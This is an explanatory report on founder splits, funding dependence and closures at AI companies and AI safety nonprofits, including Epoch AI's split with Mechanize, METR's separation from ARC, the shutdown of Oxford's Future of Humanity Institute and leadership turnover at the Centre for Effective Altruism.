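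*Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (Dina, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Murati spoke publicly about Altman's dismissal and argued that AI has too few structural checks. Murati can always outvote her own company's board, so it is not much of a check on her, and investors might reasonably ask what it is for. She could fairly answer that her votes protect the company's public purpose from investors who would prefer a quick sale. But that protection lasts only as long as she wants it to, and a rival can make her an offer too.

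## Splits and closures at small AI safety organizations

Many small AI safety nonprofits have a few dozen staff or fewer, who study the risks of AI, test models or bring new people into the field. Their founders have no shares to give up by leaving, so an AI company only has to offer them a better job. To recruit founders of Thinking Machines Lab and SSI, Meta could offer enough to make up for the shares they gave up.

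### Few funders and a small community

Funders may have more influence than anyone else over a dispute at one of these nonprofits, even though they have no vote on who runs it. Much of the money for AI safety has come from a few sources, above all the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025), whose main backers are the Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. If one funder supplies 70 percent of a $3 million annual budget and does not renew its grant, the director has to find $2.1 million elsewhere or lose most of the staff. Funders can use this power to protect a mission by withdrawing from a charity that has abandoned its purpose, but it also makes directors reluctant to tell funders they are wrong.

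A charity's board could resist such pressure, but its members often come from the same small community as the staff and funders. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, was also a trustee of Effective Ventures, the legal parent of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Trustees from this community understand the work, but they may have to judge friends or former colleagues.

Staff can also leave for AI companies. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that hiring limits its research most, and that fundraising limits hiring because AI companies pay so much. METR relies on donations, and the companies it evaluates also give it access to their models. It accepts donations from those companies' employees, except senior decision-makers, as long as those donations make up less than half of its funding, which is a loose limit for an organization whose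 value depends on its independence.

### Epoch AI and Mechanize

In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, a cofounder of the nonprofit Epoch AI, left with two of its researchers, Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil, to start a company called Mechanize. Epoch measures trends in AI, such as how much computing power developers use, and builds tests of what models can do. Mechanize planned to build simulated workplaces, tests and training data so that AI could eventually do every job in the economy. According to its website, workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year. Fortune reported that social media users mocked the plan and questioned Epoch's integrity.

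The dispute was mostly between Epoch and people who had thought of it as a safety organization. These critics pointed out that Epoch had raised money and advertised jobs among people worried about AI risk, and that its former staff would now speed up the technology. Epoch's defenders answered that it had set out to understand AI, not to slow it down, and that the three had been openly skeptical of the usual AI risk arguments.

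Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, stayed but didn't side with the critics. He said he had helped start Epoch to learn more about AI risk and had since become more skeptical of that risk. He also supported faster AI development, partly so that his older relatives could benefit in their lifetimes, but stressed that Epoch's staff held a range of views. The two founders may therefore have disagreed more with some of their supporters than with each other.

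Nobody had the authority to stop the three from leaving, and Epoch publicly wished them well. It was harder to settle what Epoch owed its donors. In early 2023 it had sought enough money to last until September 2025, so it could have spent donations from people worried about AI risk after its leaders had become less worried. One critic asked whether it should return such money or pass it on. The case for doing so depends on what Epoch told donors, and those who paid for data and forecasts received them. Sevilla noted that people who thought AI very dangerous also relied on Epoch's work.

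Someone also asked whether Mechanize would pay to use Epoch's tests. A charity cannot simply give valuable property to a former employee's company, but employees can take their knowledge with them. Epoch lost a founder, two experienced researchers and some donors' trust. If Epoch had said plainly in 2023 that it took no position on whether faster AI was good, it would probably have prevented much of the anger, though it might have lost some donations.

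### METR leaves the Alignment Research Center

METR began in 2022 as a team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano for theoretical research on making AI systems do what people intend. In September 2023 the team, then called ARC Evals, announced that its incubation at ARC was ending and that it would become a separate nonprofit. In 2024 Beth Barnes became head of research, and Emma Abele moved from president to executive director.

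No quarrel over the mission, money or staff became public when METR separated from ARC. The work was easy to divide because ARC's theorists did not need the engineers or the dealings with AI companies that METR's evaluations required. ARC had no shareholders, so nobody had to agree on a price. ARC gave up a team that became one of the best-known evaluators of AI models, but both groups stayed in the field. The word "incubation" suggests that the people involved saw the separation as a normal step rather than a defeat for either side.

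Orderly splits leave few records, so there may have been disagreements that nobody made public. Still, METR's founder stayed when someone else took over the executive role, whereas disputes over the top job helped drive Musk out of OpenAI.

### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University in 2005 with three years of funding, and it ran until 2024. Its researchers helped make the risks of advanced AI an academic subject, and Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought those risks to a wide audience. Bostrom was the institute's only founder, but it belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which controlled its hiring and handled its grants.

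In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave the Future of Humanity Institute £13.3 million, the largest donation in the history of its host faculty. The institute had about 40 staff around 2019, according to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by one of its longest-serving researchers. Much of the donation went unspent because the faculty had little capacity to process new hires, and in 2020 the faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising.

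The Future of Humanity Institute and its faculty at Oxford disagreed about how to run a research group and what counted as good research. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of the institute, told the journalist Tom Ough that the faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, whereas the institute valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". In Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, staff describe a joke unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing the 308 emails it took to get one small grant into the institute's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. During the pandemic, the institute had to pass up money to expand a COVID-19 forecasting project, partly because hiring outside software engineers through the university was too difficult.

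The faculty had complaints too. Institute staff used Gmail instead of the university's email system, traveled without risk assessments and once left the faculty paying for a guest's SIM card. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who used to work there, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". These were small offenses, but the institute had grown larger than the faculty responsible for it. The Global Priorities Institute, a similar but more conventional group in the same faculty, was still open when Ough wrote in November 2024. Most of the detail comes from the institute's side, because the faculty's chair declined to comment.

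The institute asked Open Philanthropy to press Oxford's vice-chancellor for more autonomy, which staff said was not well received. Open Philanthropy could close a small charity by not renewing a grant, but it had little power over Oxford because withdrawing its money would have hurt the institute while hardly affecting the university.

Some staff also blamed Bostrom. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the institute's program for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. His letter praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a poor delegator who put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Someone else passed the letter to the faculty, and Bostrom said this "set us back administratively by about a year". Sandberg later conceded that the institute had invested too little in university politics and had not managed to replace its informal structure as it grew.

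In January 2023 Bostrom apologized for a racist email he had sent in 1996. The university suspended him and barred him from contacting colleagues. Staff said that it then refused to discuss the institute's future with them because that was a matter for Bostrom as director. In August the university concluded that he did not hold racist views and that his apology was sincere, and he returned to work.

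By then the institute had few options left. Senior staff had considered appointing a chief executive to handle management, moving to the physics faculty or one of Oxford's colleges, or leaving the university, but they valued their connection to Oxford. Its largest team, which worked on AI governance, had left in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and became a successful independent nonprofit, the Centre for the Governance of AI. The rest of the institute might have done equally well outside Oxford, though the governance team benefited from leaving before the worst of the decline.

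Bostrom had kept staff on contracts of two or three years, because dismissing people at Oxford was almost impossible, and had renewed only about 30 percent of them. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, which let it end the institute without dismissing anyone. The researcher Lewis Hammond learned of the closure in March 2024 from an IT worker who needed his computer back, and the institute closed on April 16.

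The Future of Humanity Institute attributed its closure to "increasing administrative headwinds" in its closing statement. According to Bostrom, the university said it lacked the capacity to manage the institute and that the 1996 email had nothing to do with the decision. A lack of capacity is consistent with the trouble over hiring but doesn't fully explain the closure, since by 2022 the institute had shrunk to its 2017 size and should have been easier to manage. Its former staff now work at AI companies, government agencies and other nonprofits. Oxford lost a multidisciplinary group, and part of a large grant achieved nothing. Bostrom has said he wishes he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020.

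### Five leaders in four years

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs conferences and an online forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. Many people have entered AI safety through the movement. Between 2016 and 2019, CEA had five executive directors or chief executives. CEA's *Mistakes we've made* links some of the turnover to CEA's growth from a small umbrella body into an organization with its own projects, and the rest to "various reasons". This is not enough evidence to conclude that conflict drove anyone out.

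The trustees of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) could appoint its leaders but, by its own account, gave them and the transitions between them too little oversight. New leaders also tended to bring a different view of its purpose. CEA promised an online platform for local groups but never launched it, and it paid some grants so late that recipients got into financial difficulty. Turnover probably contributed to these failures, but CEA also attributes them to running too many projects with a staff of 20.

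CEA's 2018 handbook of effective altruism caused a public disagreement about the mission because it gave far more attention to AI than to any other cause. Supporters who cared more about global poverty or animals felt dismissed, and CEA later admitted that it had presented some of its staff's views as those of the whole movement. The disagreement resembled the conflict at the Bolivian lender BancoSol, where two groups of staff had come to distrust each other.

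The trustees then changed how they chose and supervised leaders. Max Dalton became interim director in January 2019, and they confirmed him that October after CEA's first thorough search. One trustee now reviews the director's performance twice a year. Dalton stayed until February 2023 and wrote in *Transitioning to an advisory role* that he was at risk of burning out before anyone was ready to take over. In *Suggest candidates for CEA's next Executive Director*, Claire Zabel, Dalton and Hutchinson hoped to give candidates trial work and meetings with staff. The search was careful but slow, and Zachary Robinson did not take over until February 2024. It also kept the choice within a small circle, since Dalton helped run it and Zabel worked for Open Philanthropy, a major funder of CEA.

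### Cofounders matched by incubators

Some nonprofits start in incubators, which are training programs that help people find a cofounder, choose a project and raise money. Incubators match many pairs in a similar way, so they could produce good data on how often cofounders split, but none seems to have published a rate.

Catalyze's *AI Safety Research Organization Incubator Pilot Program* proposed a three-month course for up to 20 people. It aimed for at least three in five participants to find a cofounder there and still be working with that person four months after the course ended. The pilot ran from November 2024 to February 2025 and led to 11 new organizations. Alexandra Bos, who started Catalyze, later reported that 85 percent of participants rated the in-person phase as at least three times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done, but did not report how many cofounder pairs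 were still working together.

Even meeting the target would not show how often cofounders split. If 12 of 20 participants form six pairs and all six last four months, 60 percent of participants still have their cofounder and no pair has split. If 16 participants form eight pairs and two of those pairs split, the figure is again 60 percent, but a quarter of the pairs have failed. Four months is also too short to compare well with the startup data from Walker, which follow companies for years.

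Ambitious Impact, formerly called Charity Entrepreneurship, has matched founders for years, mostly for charities in global health and animal welfare. The chief executive of one of them, a tuberculosis charity, has stayed on after the other founder left. In comments on *Spiro*, a 2026 fundraising post, the chief executive wrote that several Ambitious Impact charities had lost one founder after about two years. This often seemed right for the organization, the chief executive wrote, because by then it could support one leader with a team of managers. The comments added that other charities had done well with a single founder from the start. Ambitious Impact said it was open to solo founders for its September 2026 program.

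In the same discussion, someone from a coaching service that has worked with 40 or 50 charity founders wrote that almost all who had split up later thought they had waited too long. In the splits that seemed preventable, the founders had usually hidden their unhappiness until it turned into resentment, and agreeable people were most at risk. That fits Wasserman's explanation of why friends make unstable cofounders. But founders who seek coaching probably have more trouble than most, and those who stayed together after a bad patch might say they were glad they waited. The coach also wrote that founders almost never criticize each other in public because it would damage their careers. Published accounts therefore probably make these splits look friendlier than they were.
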